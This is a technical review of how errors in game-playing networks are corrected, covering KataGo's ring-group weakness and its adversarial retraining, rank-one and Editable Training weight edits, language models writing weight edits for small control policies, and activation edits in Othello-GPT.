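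In supervised fine-tuning, a tenfold reduction in the learning rate led to less forgetting, but the model didn't reach the same accuracy on the new task, even after ten passes through the data instead of two.

This result may not carry over to games. The NetHack agents also trained on their own moves, and without a retention method they forgot nearly everything. Training on the current network's moves affects which answers it learns in the positions it reaches, but does not bring back positions it has stopped reaching. For a Go or chess network, training on new games played from the target positions may therefore disturb the rest of the network less than training on a fixed file of old losses, but it would still need to include ordinary games.

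## The cyclic-group error in KataGo: what the repairs cost

KataGo's developers and Tseng et al. each used further training to correct KataGo's misjudgement of ring-shaped groups of stones. The developers made their repair during KataGo's normal training, so its effect on general strength is unknown. Tseng et al.'s repaired network lost about 115 Elo, although the correction may not account for all of that loss.

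### Why KataGo misjudges rings

In Go, connected stones of one colour form a group, which the opponent captures by filling all its *liberties*, the empty points next to it. A group that encloses two separate empty spaces, called *eyes*, can't be captured because the opponent can't fill both. A *cyclic group* forms a large ring, usually around some enemy stones.

KataGo's creator, David Wu, gives a simplified account of the error in the forum thread *Ars Technica article about go*, where he writes as lightvector. The network seems to have learned something like a walk along the group that adds up liberties and eyes in every direction until the group ends. When the group forms a ring, the walk keeps going round and counts the same liberties several times, so a group close to capture looks safe. Wu estimates that this shortcut works on more than 99.9% of the data from natural games, so ordinary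 training puts little pressure on the network to learn anything better. He had seen the same problem in two other Go programs, ELF and Leela Zero.

Two positions on an 11×11 board show how strongly the error depends on the ring. Tseng and colleagues had trained a Go network with a transformer in place of KataGo's convolutional layers, which combine information from neighbouring points, to test whether those layers caused the error. In the first position Black is winning, but with 512 visits the transformer network estimated White's winning chance at 79.9% on average. When the researchers broke the ring by swapping one stone, the estimate fell to 1.7%.

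Wang and colleagues exploited the error with an *adversary*, a network trained only to beat one fixed opponent. Using 600 visits per move, the adversary won 97% of games against KataGo's June 2022 network, which used 4,096, although amateur players beat the adversary. The adversary sets up a small group, lets KataGo surround it with a ring, and then slowly surrounds the ring. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the stones inside, which Tseng and colleagues consider trivial for a human player. Extra search often doesn't help because the decisive mistake can come almost any number of moves before the capture.

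### The first repair: a few games in a thousand

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began the first repair by starting 0.08% of self-play games from hand-written positions with the attack already under way. Go players online found other ring shapes that fooled the network, and the developers added those too, raising the share to a few tenths of a percent.

They had already used this method to correct KataGo's play in the Flying Dagger, a notoriously difficult corner opening. Tseng and colleagues trained their transformer network without the Flying Dagger positions, and it lost a game to a professional after misplaying that opening.

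Training on the ring positions took several hundred million steps to have much effect on the original adversary's win rate. The June 2022 network, playing without search, had lost all 1,048 of its games against this adversary, even with a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early. By May 2023, according to the project page *Early adversarial training*, KataGo won 1,882 of 2,000 games against the same adversary, also without search.

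Researchers could still beat each new KataGo network by training the adversary further. The table shows results at various stages of the repair.

| KataGo network | Adversary | KataGo's visits | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, before the repair | Original | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023 | Original | 1 | 6% |
| May 2023 | Retrained against this network | 4,096 | 47% |
| May 2023 | Retrained against this network | 100,000 | 17.5% (40 games) |
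| December 2023 | Retrained during 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | Retrained during 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024 | Retrained during 2023 | 4,096 | 3% |
| May 2024 | Retrained against this network | 4,096 | 75% |
| May 2024 | Retrained against this network | 65,536 | 56% |

The drop from 65% to 3% came after Wu added positions from that adversary's games to KataGo's training data in February 2024. The adversary had beaten every earlier KataGo network of the same design, so the added positions probably caused the drop.

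The adversary that won 75% of its games against the May 2024 network used a larger, more oblong ring. Tseng and colleagues made it by retraining an existing adversary for 293 GPU-days, 0.7% of the 41,511 GPU-days they estimate it took to train KataGo's network.

Wu also added positions from a different attack, in which KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones and then needs to capture one back. A rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture, and a group that the adversary seemed to have lost survives. This *gift attack* won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits. It won none of 200 games against the May 2024 network, though its true win rate could still be as high as 1.5%.

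The result is weaker evidence of a correction than it looks, because the gift adversary was closely fitted to one network. The adversary won no games against the June 2022 network even at four visits, although Wu found that older networks also misjudge positions from the attack. The May 2024 network could therefore still misjudge such positions but never enter them against this adversary.

### Why nobody knows what the first repair cost

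The May 2024 network was slightly stronger than the December 2023 one, with estimated ratings of 3967 and 3951 at 64 visits. The repair could still have weakened the network, because KataGo's ordinary training continued throughout and could have offset the loss. Between the last network before the repair and the May 2024 network, KataGo generated another 1.26 billion training examples, which increased its total by 41%.

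The developers made other changes at the same time as the repair. In March 2023 they raised the search used for KataGo's policy training from 1,500 visits to 2,000. According to KataGo's news page, they also introduced a new network design that month, trained at a much higher learning rate than the other networks. The gains from these changes could easily hide a loss of 10 or 20 Elo from the repair.

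Measuring the collateral damage would have required a second training run, identical except that it left out the ring positions, and then a match between the two resulting networks. Nobody has published such a comparison. There is some reason to expect only a small loss of strength, since more than 99% of the games started from other positions.

### The second repair: nine rounds against new adversaries

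Tseng and colleagues were more willing than KataGo's developers to give up general strength. They started from the June 2022 network and the original adversary. In each of nine rounds, they trained KataGo against a frozen copy of the latest adversary until KataGo's win rate stopped rising, then trained the adversary against the new KataGo network. KataGo played 18% of its training games against the adversary and the rest against itself.

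In each round, KataGo soon won more than 95% of games at 256 visits against the adversary it was training on. It rarely reached 100%, even though the adversary played badly in every other respect. The final network also beat the adversaries from earlier rounds, probably in part because their games stayed in the training data.

The measured progress depended on the number of visits. In the last round, KataGo's win rate stayed around 97% at 300 visits but rose from 49% to 74% at eight visits, so testing only at 300 visits would have missed most of the improvement.

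Tseng and colleagues then tested the final network against three adversaries trained to beat it, all of which attacked using rings. One continued training from the previous round's adversary and won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. The other two had no access to the networks from earlier rounds. They won 81% and 91% of games at 512 visits, but only 4% and 5% at 4,096.

Over the nine rounds, training the adversaries to find attacks took 5,114 GPU-days, while training KataGo to defend against them took 282.

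### Choosing the data mix and the learning rate

Before the nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues ran an experiment to decide how much ordinary play to include. They trained the June 2022 network on ten mixes of its recent self-play data and data from games in which KataGo had trained against the original adversary, for 25 million steps each. The share of self-play data was 25%, 50%, 75%, 80%, 85%, 90%, 92.5%, 95%, 97.5% or 99%.

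They played the trained networks against the original network to measure general strength, and against the adversary to measure the correction. With 80% self-play data or less, the network often lost a lot of strength. With 95% or more, it improved more slowly against the adversary. They chose 90%, which corrected the error quickly without an apparent loss of strength.

These percentages refer to training data rather than games. A self-play game provides twice as much policy data as a game against the adversary, because the network learns from the moves of both sides. If a share $s$ of the games is self-play, its share of the policy data is

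$$\frac{2s}{1+s}$$

In the second repair, the 82% of games that were self-play therefore provided 90% of the data. Strength often fell when self-play made up 80% or less of the data, which corresponds to about two-thirds of the games or fewer. Anyone who set self-play to 82% of the data, rather than 82% of the games, would be close to that range.

The first repair used well under 1% corrective games, which is very cautious compared with these mixes, and needed several hundred million steps to have much effect against the original adversary. In the second repair, KataGo's win rate at 300 visits against the same adversary levelled off after 16 million steps. The comparison is rough because the two repairs used different networks and different kinds of corrective game, but it is consistent with the mix experiment, where cautious mixes corrected the error more slowly.

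The learning rate also affected how much strength the network lost. KataGo's developers had already lowered it by the time they trained the June 2022 network, and when Tseng and colleagues restored the default rate, the network quickly became much weaker. They divided the rate by 10 instead. After settling on the mix, they also tried dividing it by 2.5, 5 and 20. Dividing by 5 still left the rate too high and gave worse progress, while dividing by 20 was not noticeably better than dividing by 10. Within this range, a higher learning rate did not make up for the lost strength by correcting the error faster.

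Tseng and colleagues describe these results but don't give the win rates. The experiment covered only one attack and ran for 25 million steps, about a tenth of the 256 million used for the full repair. A mix that looks harmless at that point may still do damage later.

### The loss of general strength

With both networks at 4,096 visits, the final network lost 66% of its games against the June 2022 network it had started from. The Elo formula gives a loss of

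$$400\log_{10}\frac{0.66}{0.34} \approx 115$$

Tseng and colleagues estimate the loss at 107 Elo, based on games against the original network at several visit counts. They found that every network from the earlier rounds was slightly weaker than the original.

They do not state how many games the 66% is based on. In related tests, the same research group played between 40 and 2,000 games. The table shows the 95% interval for several possible numbers of games, assuming no draws.

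| Games played | 95% interval for the loss in Elo |
|---|---|
| 40 | 9 to 248 |
| 100 | 47 to 193 |
| 200 | 66 to 169 |
| 400 | 80 to 153 |
| 1,000 | 93 to 138 |

The loss is very unlikely to be due to chance, since even 40 games would rule out equal strength at the usual 5% level. Its size is less certain. If the match had 400 games, losses of 80 and 150 Elo would both be plausible.

The network scored 16 percentage points below an even result, a loss too large to come only from rare positions. If it would otherwise have won half of the affected games and the damage made it lose all of them, its score in those games would fall by 50 points, so at least 32% of all games would have to be affected. The share would have to be higher if the damage turned only some of those wins into losses.

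For comparison, the transformer network gained an estimated 111 Elo when Tseng and colleagues doubled its search from 32,768 to 65,536 visits. The repaired network was still far stronger than any human. Its estimated rating at 4,096 visits was 5017, while the highest rating any human had reached on the same scale was 3877.

Even a simple rule can measurably weaken a program. Wang and colleagues tested the rule that stops KataGo from passing too early by playing KataGo with the rule against KataGo without it. The version with the rule won 456 of 1,000 games without search and 461 of 1,000 at 2,048 visits. They describe the two versions as about equally strong, but these scores correspond to losses of 31 and 27 Elo, each with a margin of error of about 22.

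### What else could have caused the loss

Tseng and colleagues simplified KataGo's self-play for the repair, so the ordinary games in the mix differed from those in KataGo's normal training. That training varies the *komi* (the extra points White receives for moving second) and sometimes gives one side a handicap, which exposes KataGo to a wider range of positions.

| KataGo's normal training | Second repair | Possible effect |
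|---|---|---|
| Several rule sets | One rule set | Weaker play under other rules |
| Random komi and handicap games | Both switched off | Less practice in uneven games |
| Some games branch off from others or begin with moves taken directly from the policy | Both switched off | Fewer unusual positions |
| 1,500 visits for the moves that train the policy | 300 visits | Policy learns from a weaker search |
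| About 14% of games start from custom positions | Probably none | Lost skill in rare openings, such as the Flying Dagger |

The last row is uncertain because Tseng and colleagues say they had no access to the custom positions, but they discuss this only for their transformer network.

Using a single rule set for the repair probably explains little of the 115 Elo loss, since the test match used the same rules, but it could mean that the loss is larger under other rules. The weaker search is a more likely cause, because the policy learns to imitate it.

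The mix experiment suggests that these differences may matter. Its training data was 90% self-play from KataGo's normal training, which seemed to be enough to protect the network's strength. The full repair used the same proportion of new, simplified self-play data, and the network became clearly weaker. But the full repair also lasted ten times as long and involved nine adversaries instead of one, and either difference could explain the loss.

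Training the June 2022 network on the simplified self-play alone, for the same number of steps, would help separate these causes. If that network also lost about 100 Elo, the games against the adversaries would have caused very little of the damage, and if it lost nothing, they would have caused most of it.

Using the original network as the opponent may also have exaggerated the loss. That network does not recognise when a ring is in danger, so it rarely attacks one. A corrected network that gives up a few points to avoid a dangerous ring therefore gets nothing in return. However, dangerous rings are so rare in ordinary games that this effect can hardly explain losses spread over a third of them.

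### New attacks are not necessarily new damage

If a corrected network loses to a new ring attack and the original network also misevaluated those positions, the correction was too narrow and left part of the target error in place. Fixing this requires more varied corrective positions. If the original network evaluated them correctly, the correction caused collateral damage, which calls for more ordinary data or smaller changes.

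The known ring attacks suggest the correction was too narrow. The adversary that won 75% of its games against the May 2024 network also beat older KataGo networks of the same design. In the second repair, the last adversary beat the networks from every round, including at 4,096 visits. These weaknesses therefore existed before the latest corrective training.

The gift attack shows why a match against the original network can be misleading here. The attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 network and none against the June 2022 one, but Wu found that older networks misjudge the same positions, which suggests that the training in between did not create the weakness. An adversary wins only if it can lead its opponent into such a position, and one trained against a particular network may fail to do so against another. It is more reliable to show both networks the positions from the adversary's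 winning games and compare their moves and value estimates.

Neither repair taught KataGo a defence that works in every ring fight, and the variety of rings helps explain why. In a comment on the post *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer describes the number of different ring fights as combinatorially large. The fights differ in the size of the ring, whether it has an eye, how large the eye is, and how loosely the stones are connected.

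The second repair did help against some new attacks. The adversary that had won 65% of games against the December 2023 network won only 5% against the second repair's final network, which had never trained against it. Resistance to this adversary improved over the first four rounds and then levelled off. The last adversary from the second repair won 36% of games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits.

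Tseng and colleagues measured general strength through games, so their results don't show whether either repair made KataGo worse at particular kinds of ordinary position, such as safe rings. Wu mentions one such ring, the *two-headed dragon*, which can survive with "false" eyes that would not normally keep a group alive. A network trained on many games in which rings die might start to treat safe ones as lost. Pairs of safe and endangered rings would be good contrast positions for checking this.

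### Later networks and other designs

Tseng and colleagues tested KataGo networks only up to May 2024, so their results do not cover the larger, stronger networks that KataGo's developers began releasing that month. KataGo is still improving through further training, according to its release notes for version 1.16.5. An adversary's 75% win rate against the May 2024 network therefore does not show how well a current network would defend, especially since developers can train it on positions from known attacks.

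Changing the network's design has only partly helped. The transformer network lost 78% of its games at 65,536 visits to an adversary retrained against it. *ResTNet* (2024), which Tseng and colleagues also cite, describes a Go network that combines convolutional and transformer layers. This network beats a convolutional network of similar size and does better on a set of ring positions, but is still vulnerable to them.

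## Changing weights directly

For the simplest weight edit, which alters one layer, a short formula gives the side effect on every other input to that layer.

### The rank-one edit

Most layers multiply a list of numbers $k$, the layer's input, by a matrix of weights $W$ to produce an output $Wk$. Suppose a position with the target error gives the layer the input $k^*$, and the network would play the right move if the layer produced $v^*$ instead of $Wk^*$. The edit has to add the difference $r = v^* - Wk^*$. The smallest change to the matrix that does this, measured by the sum of squared changes, is

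$$W' = W + \frac{r\,k^{*\top}}{k^*\cdot k^*}$$

Multiplying $W'$ by $k^*$ gives $Wk^* + r$, which is $v^*$. The added matrix has *rank one*, which means that all its rows are multiples of a single vector, here $k^*$. For any other input $k$, the output changes by

$$W'k - Wk = \frac{k^*\cdot k}{k^*\cdot k^*}\; r$$

The fraction is the *overlap* of $k$ with $k^*$. An input at right angles to $k^*$ has zero overlap, so its output doesn't change. If the overlap is negative, the output moves in the opposite direction.

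For example, suppose a layer has two inputs, one output and weights $W = (1, 1)$. Its output for $k^* = (1, 0)$ is 1 and should be 3, so $r = 2$ and the edited weights are $(3, 1)$. The input $k = (0.6, 0.8)$ has an overlap of 0.6 with $k^*$, so its output also rises, from 1.4 to 2.6. This rise of 1.2 is 60% of the change intended for $k^*$. One step of ordinary training on one input also adds a rank-one matrix to such a layer, so the same overlap is a factor in gradient interference.

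Researchers developed these edits mainly for language models. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) introduced ROME, which changes single facts and takes its update rule from earlier work by Bau and colleagues. *Key-Locked Rank One Editing for Text-to-Image Personalization* (2023) describes ROME in three steps. ROME first averages the layer's input over several texts that mention the subject to get $k^*$. It then searches for an output $v^*$ that leads the model to the new answer, and finally uses a formula to calculate the new weights.

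In a chess network, the average could cover several positions where the network makes the target error, and the search could look for an output that leads the policy to the right move. *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) notes that researchers have also edited discriminative models, which sort inputs into classes. A policy is similar because it chooses among legal moves.

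### Weighting by ordinary inputs

ROME does not use the smallest change to the matrix. It uses the change that disturbs ordinary inputs least. Let $C$ be the average of $kk^\top$ over many ordinary inputs, which is their covariance if they average to zero. Write the edit as $W' = W + r\,a^\top$, with $a \cdot k^* = 1$ so that $k^*$ still receives the full change. An ordinary input $k$ then receives the share $a \cdot k$, and the average square of this share is $a^\top C a$. Minimising that average under the condition $a \cdot k^* = 1$ gives

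$$a = \frac{C^{-1}k^*}{k^{*\top}C^{-1}k^*}, \qquad \text{share received by } k = \frac{k^{*\top}C^{-1}k}{k^{*\top}C^{-1}k^*}$$

The overlap formula is the special case in which ordinary inputs use all directions equally. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) explains that $C^{-1}$ shrinks the edit along directions that many ordinary inputs use and enlarges it along directions that few use.

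Suppose 90% of ordinary inputs in the two-dimensional example are $(0.6, 0.8)$ and the other 10% are $(0.8, -0.6)$. The weighted edit then changes $W$ to about $(3, -0.25)$ instead of $(3, 1)$.

| Input | Share of ordinary inputs | Change received, plain edit | Change received, weighted edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $k^* = (1, 0)$ | – | 100% | 100% |
| $(0.6, 0.8)$ | 90% | 60% | 10% |
| $(0.8, -0.6)$ | 10% | 80% | 118% |
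| Average over ordinary inputs | | 62% | 21% |

The average effect falls by two-thirds, but the rarer input now receives more than the full change. Weighting can therefore move damage from common positions to rare ones, where it is least likely to show up in a match. This makes puzzles from rare themes even more necessary for testing a weighted edit than a plain one.

Weighting also does little to protect a contrast position whose internal input is almost the same as $k^*$. Such a position receives nearly the full change with or without weighting, unless the small difference lies in a direction that rarely appears in ordinary inputs. The editor can look for a layer where the two inputs differ more.

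In a board-game network, one position supplies many inputs to the same matrix. Leela applies the same weights to each of the 64 squares, and KataGo's convolutional layers apply theirs at all 361 points of a full-size board. An edit meant for one corner therefore acts wherever an overlapping input occurs. Later layers transform the result, so 60% of the change in one layer's output may or may not change the chosen move. The formula can help a tester find positions at risk, but the whole network must be tested to determine whether its play got worse.

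### Editable Training

An alternative is to prepare the network for corrections before anyone knows what they will be. *Editable Neural Networks* (Sinitsin, Plokhotnyuk and colleagues, 2020) describes one such method, Editable Training. To correct a mistake, the editor takes up to ten gradient steps on the misclassified example, stopping as soon as the network gives the desired answer. The earlier training lets these few steps fix the mistake with little change to the network's other outputs.

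During the preparation, the program repeatedly makes a trial edit and then adjusts the unedited weights to reduce

$$L_{\text{base}} + c_{\text{edit}}\,L_{\text{edit}} + c_{\text{loc}}\,L_{\text{loc}}$$

$L_{\text{base}}$ is the ordinary training loss. $L_{\text{edit}}$ is positive if the trial edit failed to produce the desired answer. $L_{\text{loc}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between predictions on other examples before and after the trial edit. The two constants weight the edit's success and its side effects.

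Sinitsin and colleagues measured side effects by *drawdown*, their term for the absolute difference between the error rates on the whole test set before and after an edit, averaged over 1,000 separate edits. Their first experiment used CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. Each edit gave one test image a random, usually wrong, label.

| Training and editing method | Error rate before editing | Drawdown |
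|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, plain gradient descent on all layers | 6.3% | 3.8% |
| Ordinary training, RMSProp on one block of layers | 6.3% | 1.77% |
| The same, with elastic weight consolidation | 6.3% | 1.24% |
| Editable Training, RMSProp on the same block | 6.31% | 0.86% |
| Editable Training with ten times the $c_{\text{loc}}$ | 7.19% | 0.65% |

RMSProp is gradient descent with a separate step size for each weight, based on the recent size of its gradient. Switching to it and editing only one block of layers cut the drawdown by more than half without any preparation. Editable Training halved it again with almost no loss of accuracy. The heaviest penalty on side effects reduced the drawdown a little further but raised the error rate by almost a percentage point before any edits.

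Changing fewer weights sometimes did more damage. With plain gradient descent, drawdown was 3.8% when all the layers were edited and 18.3% when only the first block was. In the ordinarily trained network, the damage fell mostly on images of the same class as the edited one, which is a good reason to test nearby positions after editing a game-playing network's weights.

Drawdown has the same weakness as an overall puzzle solve rate, because newly right answers cancel newly wrong ones. Sinitsin and colleagues define an edit's *locality* by how many predictions change on a control set, which would count both kinds of change, but they report drawdown in their tables.

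They also corrected real mistakes, on 1,000 photographs that image classifiers find very hard. Editing an ordinary pretrained network changed the error rate on 50,000 other images by 4.54 points on average. The average change was 0.15 points after fine-tuning with the best version of Editable Training, and 1.62 points after fine-tuning without the editing terms, so the preparation for editing explains only part of the improvement.

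To test whether corrections carried over to similar images, Sinitsin and colleagues paired each photograph with the most similar image in the test set. After they edited the network to relabel altered copies of the photograph, it gave altered copies of the paired image the same new label in about 86% of cases. They chose the pairs by similarity rather than by class, so the new label may be wrong for the paired image in some of these cases.

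The experiments covered images and translation but no board games. Training from scratch took about 2.5 times as long as usual. An existing network such as KataGo's would need fine-tuning first, which could itself cause damage. A fair test would therefore compare the edited network with the original network before fine-tuning.

### Repairing small control policies in 2026

In 2026, researchers had language models write weight edits. In a blog post, Takehi and colleagues at MIT described giving OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the weights of small networks as text. Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains* dates the post to 2 November. Kundu's *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) summarises their results and repeats the experiments on other networks with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

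One of Takehi and colleagues' networks controlled a simulated car that ran into a ramp and stalled. Astra changed about 6,000 of the network's weights in a single reply, and the car then succeeded in every test episode.

Kundu trained two policies to fail. In MountainCar, a car in a valley has to swing back and forth to gain enough speed to reach a flag on the hill. Kundu rewarded the policy for moving right at every step, so it always pushed right and never reached the flag. In LunarLander, a spacecraft has to land between two flags, and the policy only hovered. Claude received the task's source code, the weights and a recording of one failed episode. It wrote five edits for each policy and could not test them.

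| Policy | Weights | Success before | Success after the best edit | Weights changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takehi and colleagues' car | 171,664 | Stalled at the ramp | 100% | 3.5% |
| MountainCar | 4,547 | 0% | 100% | 1.5% |
| LunarLander | 4,996 | 0% | 85.6% | 19.2% |

Each percentage after editing comes from 1,024 episodes. All five MountainCar edits reached at least 99.9%, while the LunarLander edits ranged from 67.7% to 85.6%.

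Kundu describes the edits as grafted controllers rather than repairs. In MountainCar, Claude turned one hidden unit into a detector for the direction of movement and connected it to the outputs so that the car pushes in the direction it is already moving. In LunarLander, Claude rebuilt from memory a controller that comes with the simulator. Nine of the ten edits switched the trained units off. The tenth, the best MountainCar edit, changed only 1.5% of the weights, but its new signal was strong enough to override the trained units whenever the car was moving. Changing a small share of the weights therefore doesn't imply a small change in behaviour. The edit to Takehi and colleagues' car was closer to a narrow correction, because its added path switched off after the ramp and left the trained network in control.

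Kundu does not report testing the edited policies on anything but the repaired tasks, and for Takehi and colleagues' car gives only the success rate on the repaired task. Kundu's two policies also had little general ability that an edit could damage. They had already failed in all 1,024 episodes, so even a crude edit could not turn a success into a failure.

The original MountainCar policy had one good behavior, pushing right when the car was at rest. Four of the five edits removed it, so the car rolled left first, which added about 11 steps on average and caused one failure in 1,024 episodes. The 99.9% success rate barely reflects this loss, although these edits changed the first move of every episode.

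Kundu tested more widely after editing a small language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, which often repeats itself until it runs out of space. Claude's edits raised its score on a set of mathematics problems from 6.7% to between 51.4% and 58.1%. Scores on school arithmetic and on following instructions also rose. These extra tests are weak evidence about collateral damage, because the repetition had held down those scores too. A second model, Gemma 3 270M, rarely repeats itself and so had little to gain. Claude's edit lowered its mathematics score from 9.2% to 8.3%, with a 95% interval for the change from −1.9 to +0.2 points. The interval includes both no damage and the loss of a fifth of the original score.

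The approach seems unlikely to work on a specific error in a strong Go or chess network. Leela has about 24,000 times as many weights as the MountainCar policy. Fazl Barez, an Oxford researcher quoted by Hindustan Times, thinks Astra's abilities probably emerged only because its training included people's earlier experiments of this kind. Kundu's results also suggest that recall matters, since Claude's edits used textbook controllers, and no textbook has a short formula for judging every ring-shaped group in Go.

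### Weight edits in Go, chess and Othello

A limited search of research preprints found no study that edited the weights of a Go, chess or Othello network to correct a specific error and then tested the network with matches or puzzles. The search did not cover the project pages of KataGo, Leela and Stockfish, whose developers may have tried this.

The nearest example is a 9×9 Go network in Kundu's study. All 1.48 million weights started at zero, and Claude set them with code it wrote from the rules and its knowledge of Go. In three of the four runs, Claude could test the current weights in batches of 128 games and then edit them. The network adds up bonuses for each move, such as for capturing stones or saving a group with one liberty left. In the longest run, better handling of such groups raised the win rate against the largest opponent from 62% to 84%.

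Another edit in that run made the network weaker. Claude added a bonus for escaping from capture, but a group that tries to escape is often caught in a ladder and captured anyway, with more stones lost. The bonus was right in some positions and wrong in others that looked similar, like a correction applied too broadly. No more than 2% of the network's weights were non-zero, so a new feature could have its own units. It could still do harm because all the bonuses are added into one score per move, and a bonus that is too large makes the network pass over better moves.

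Batches of 128 games can reveal only large effects. The final weights from the longest run won 91.8% of one batch against the largest opponent and 83.2% of another. By the Elo formula, those results put the network 420 and 278 points above that opponent. The opponents were also weak. A simple program that captures when it can, and otherwise plays almost at random, won 42% of its games against the largest of them.

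Studies that switch off parts of a chess network suggest what an edit there might disturb. Jenner and colleagues blocked some of the attention heads in the Leela network, which pass information between squares. They chose heads that follow the moves of one type of piece and blocked them only at the relevant square. In 60% of their puzzles, this lowered the log odds of the top move by at least 1.5, enough to reduce a probability of 90% to 67%. Blocking the heads for other types of piece, or blocking a random square, had little effect.

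These interventions act while the network runs, but setting a head's output weights to zero would permanently disable it in every position. Jenner and colleagues think the heads probably also do simpler work unrelated to looking ahead, so a permanent edit could do more damage than tests on the puzzles would show. The damage may also depend on the puzzle's theme. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) compared two heads in the same layer on puzzles with five-move solutions. One did more to carry information from later moves back to the first move when the puzzle ended in checkmate, and the other did more in puzzles without checkmate.

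*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports that removing neurons that follow simple rules about the board made Othello-GPT, a network trained to predict legal Othello moves, much worse at that task. The experiment did not measure playing strength.

Fujita's dropout experiments disabled units and then tested the network in games, but the units were random and the aim was to weaken the network. Sandmann and colleagues ran a tournament between policies from different layers of Leela and found that strength rose quickly over the early and late layers but hardly at all over the middle ones. The middle layers may still be unsafe to edit, because the later layers depend on their computations, even if those computations add little to a policy read out at that depth.

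## Editing the board inside Othello-GPT and a chess language model

Some of the most exact tests of activation edits use networks that only continue written game records. Researchers can read the board position from such a network's activations, edit the activations to change one square, and see which moves the network then predicts. The rules determine which moves are legal on the changed board, so researchers don't need an engine to judge the predictions.

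These edits put a false board into a network that had the right one, so they don't correct an error. But someone correcting a network that misreads the board could use the same technique and would face the same side effects. More seriously, the tests check only whether moves are legal. Neither network uses search, and the Othello network learned from random games, so the results give little information about playing strength.

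### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. A legal move traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs. Every trapped disc then changes colour. One move can flip several discs, so a disc's colour can depend on many earlier moves.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained Othello-GPT to predict the next move from the list of squares played so far. It is a transformer with eight layers and 512 activations per move at each layer, and it never receives the board or the rules. It learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, so the ideal prediction gives every legal move the same probability. On new games, its top prediction was illegal in only 0.01% of positions. The rate was only 0.02% when Li and colleagues excluded every training game that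 began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, so the network can't simply have memorised games.

They then trained probes to predict from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes, which only take weighted sums of the activations, got at least 20% of squares wrong. Probes with one hidden layer got as few as 1.7% wrong. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that linear probes also work if they classify discs as "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player to move. Those probes classified 99.6% of squares correctly at the best layer.

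### Flipping one disc

An accurate probe shows only that the activations encode the state of the board. To test whether the network uses this information, Li and colleagues changed the colour of one disc in the activations and left the list of moves unchanged. The procedure has five steps.

1. Run the network on an unfinished game and stop after the fourth layer.
2. Feed the activations for the latest move to the probe, and calculate its loss against a board with one disc flipped.
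3. Change the activations by gradient descent until the probe reads the flipped disc. The weights of the network and the probe stay fixed, and each step has the form

$$x' = x - \alpha\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial x}$$

where $x$ is the list of activations, $L$ is the probe's loss and $\alpha$ is the step size.

4. Run the next layer on the changed activations, edit its output in the same way, and continue to the eighth layer.
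5. Count the legal moves on the altered board, $N$. Take the network's $N$ most probable moves, and add the number of illegal moves among them to the number of legal moves missing from them.

Li and colleagues tested the edit on 1,000 altered boards that legal play could have produced and 1,000 that it could not. The edit reduced the average error from 2.68 to 0.12 on the reachable boards and from 2.59 to 0.06 on the unreachable ones. The unreachable boards are the stricter test because they cannot have occurred in the training games.

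By this definition, every illegal move in the top $N$ takes the place of a legal one, so each mistake counts twice. An average of 0.12 therefore means that at most 60 of the 1,000 reachable cases contained any mistake. The limit for the unreachable boards is 30.

### Why the next layer undoes an edit

Li and colleagues repeated the edit at every later layer because a single edit often did not last. In one example, they flipped the disc on C4 after the fifth layer, and the probe there read the new colour, but the probe one layer later read the old one. After they repeated the edit at further layers, the network stopped restoring the old colour.

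Editing one layer is probably not enough mainly because the edit changes only the activations for the latest move. The network also keeps activations for every earlier move, and its attention heads copy information from these at each layer. That information still describes the original game, so the next layer can rebuild the old colour from it. Each layer of a transformer also adds its result to the activations it receives instead of replacing them, so earlier contributions remain available. Nanda and colleagues also had to edit several layers before the predictions changed. They suggest this second explanation, along with the possibility that later layers compensate for the edit, as sometimes happens in language models when researchers disable a component.

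A second copy of the board in the same activations is a less likely cause. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* reports an experiment that removed the directions a linear probe uses to read the board after layer 5. A newly trained probe was afterward right only 33% of the time, no better than guessing among three options.

Choosing which layers to edit is a compromise. The earliest layers do not yet represent the board reliably, so an edit there can do harm, while an edit made too late leaves too little computation to turn the new board into new moves. *MetaOthello* (2026), which repeated these edits on networks trained on several versions of Othello, notes that editing every layer has the strongest effect but may overshoot. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) points out that single-layer edits also had some effect in Li and colleagues' experiment.

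### Simpler edits with linear probes

Nanda and colleagues replaced the gradient steps with a single addition at each layer:

$$x' = x + \alpha\,p$$

Here $p$ is the linear probe's vector for the new state of the square, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the edit. They add the square's "mine" vector to turn an opponent's disc into one of the player's own, or its "empty" vector to erase a disc. They use the same error count, again with 1,000 cases per test.

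| Change | No edit | Gradient edit | Linear edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip one disc | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Erase one disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Edit after move 30 | 1.99 | – | 0.11 |
| Remove the sign that a disc has just flipped | 1.69 | – | 0.49 |

The linear edit was about as good as the gradient method for flipping a disc. The last row uses a different probe, which detects whether the latest move flipped a disc. Subtracting its vector changed the predictions in the expected direction but left nearly five times as many errors as flipping the disc directly.

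Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, edited one layer at a time and changed the whole board. They took two games that differed only in the last move and used an inverted linear probe to calculate activations that matched the first game's board. They put these into the network while it processed the second game. Then they compared its scores for all moves with those for the first game using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of scores are proportional. This measure can't be converted into an error count, so their results are hard to compare with those in the table.

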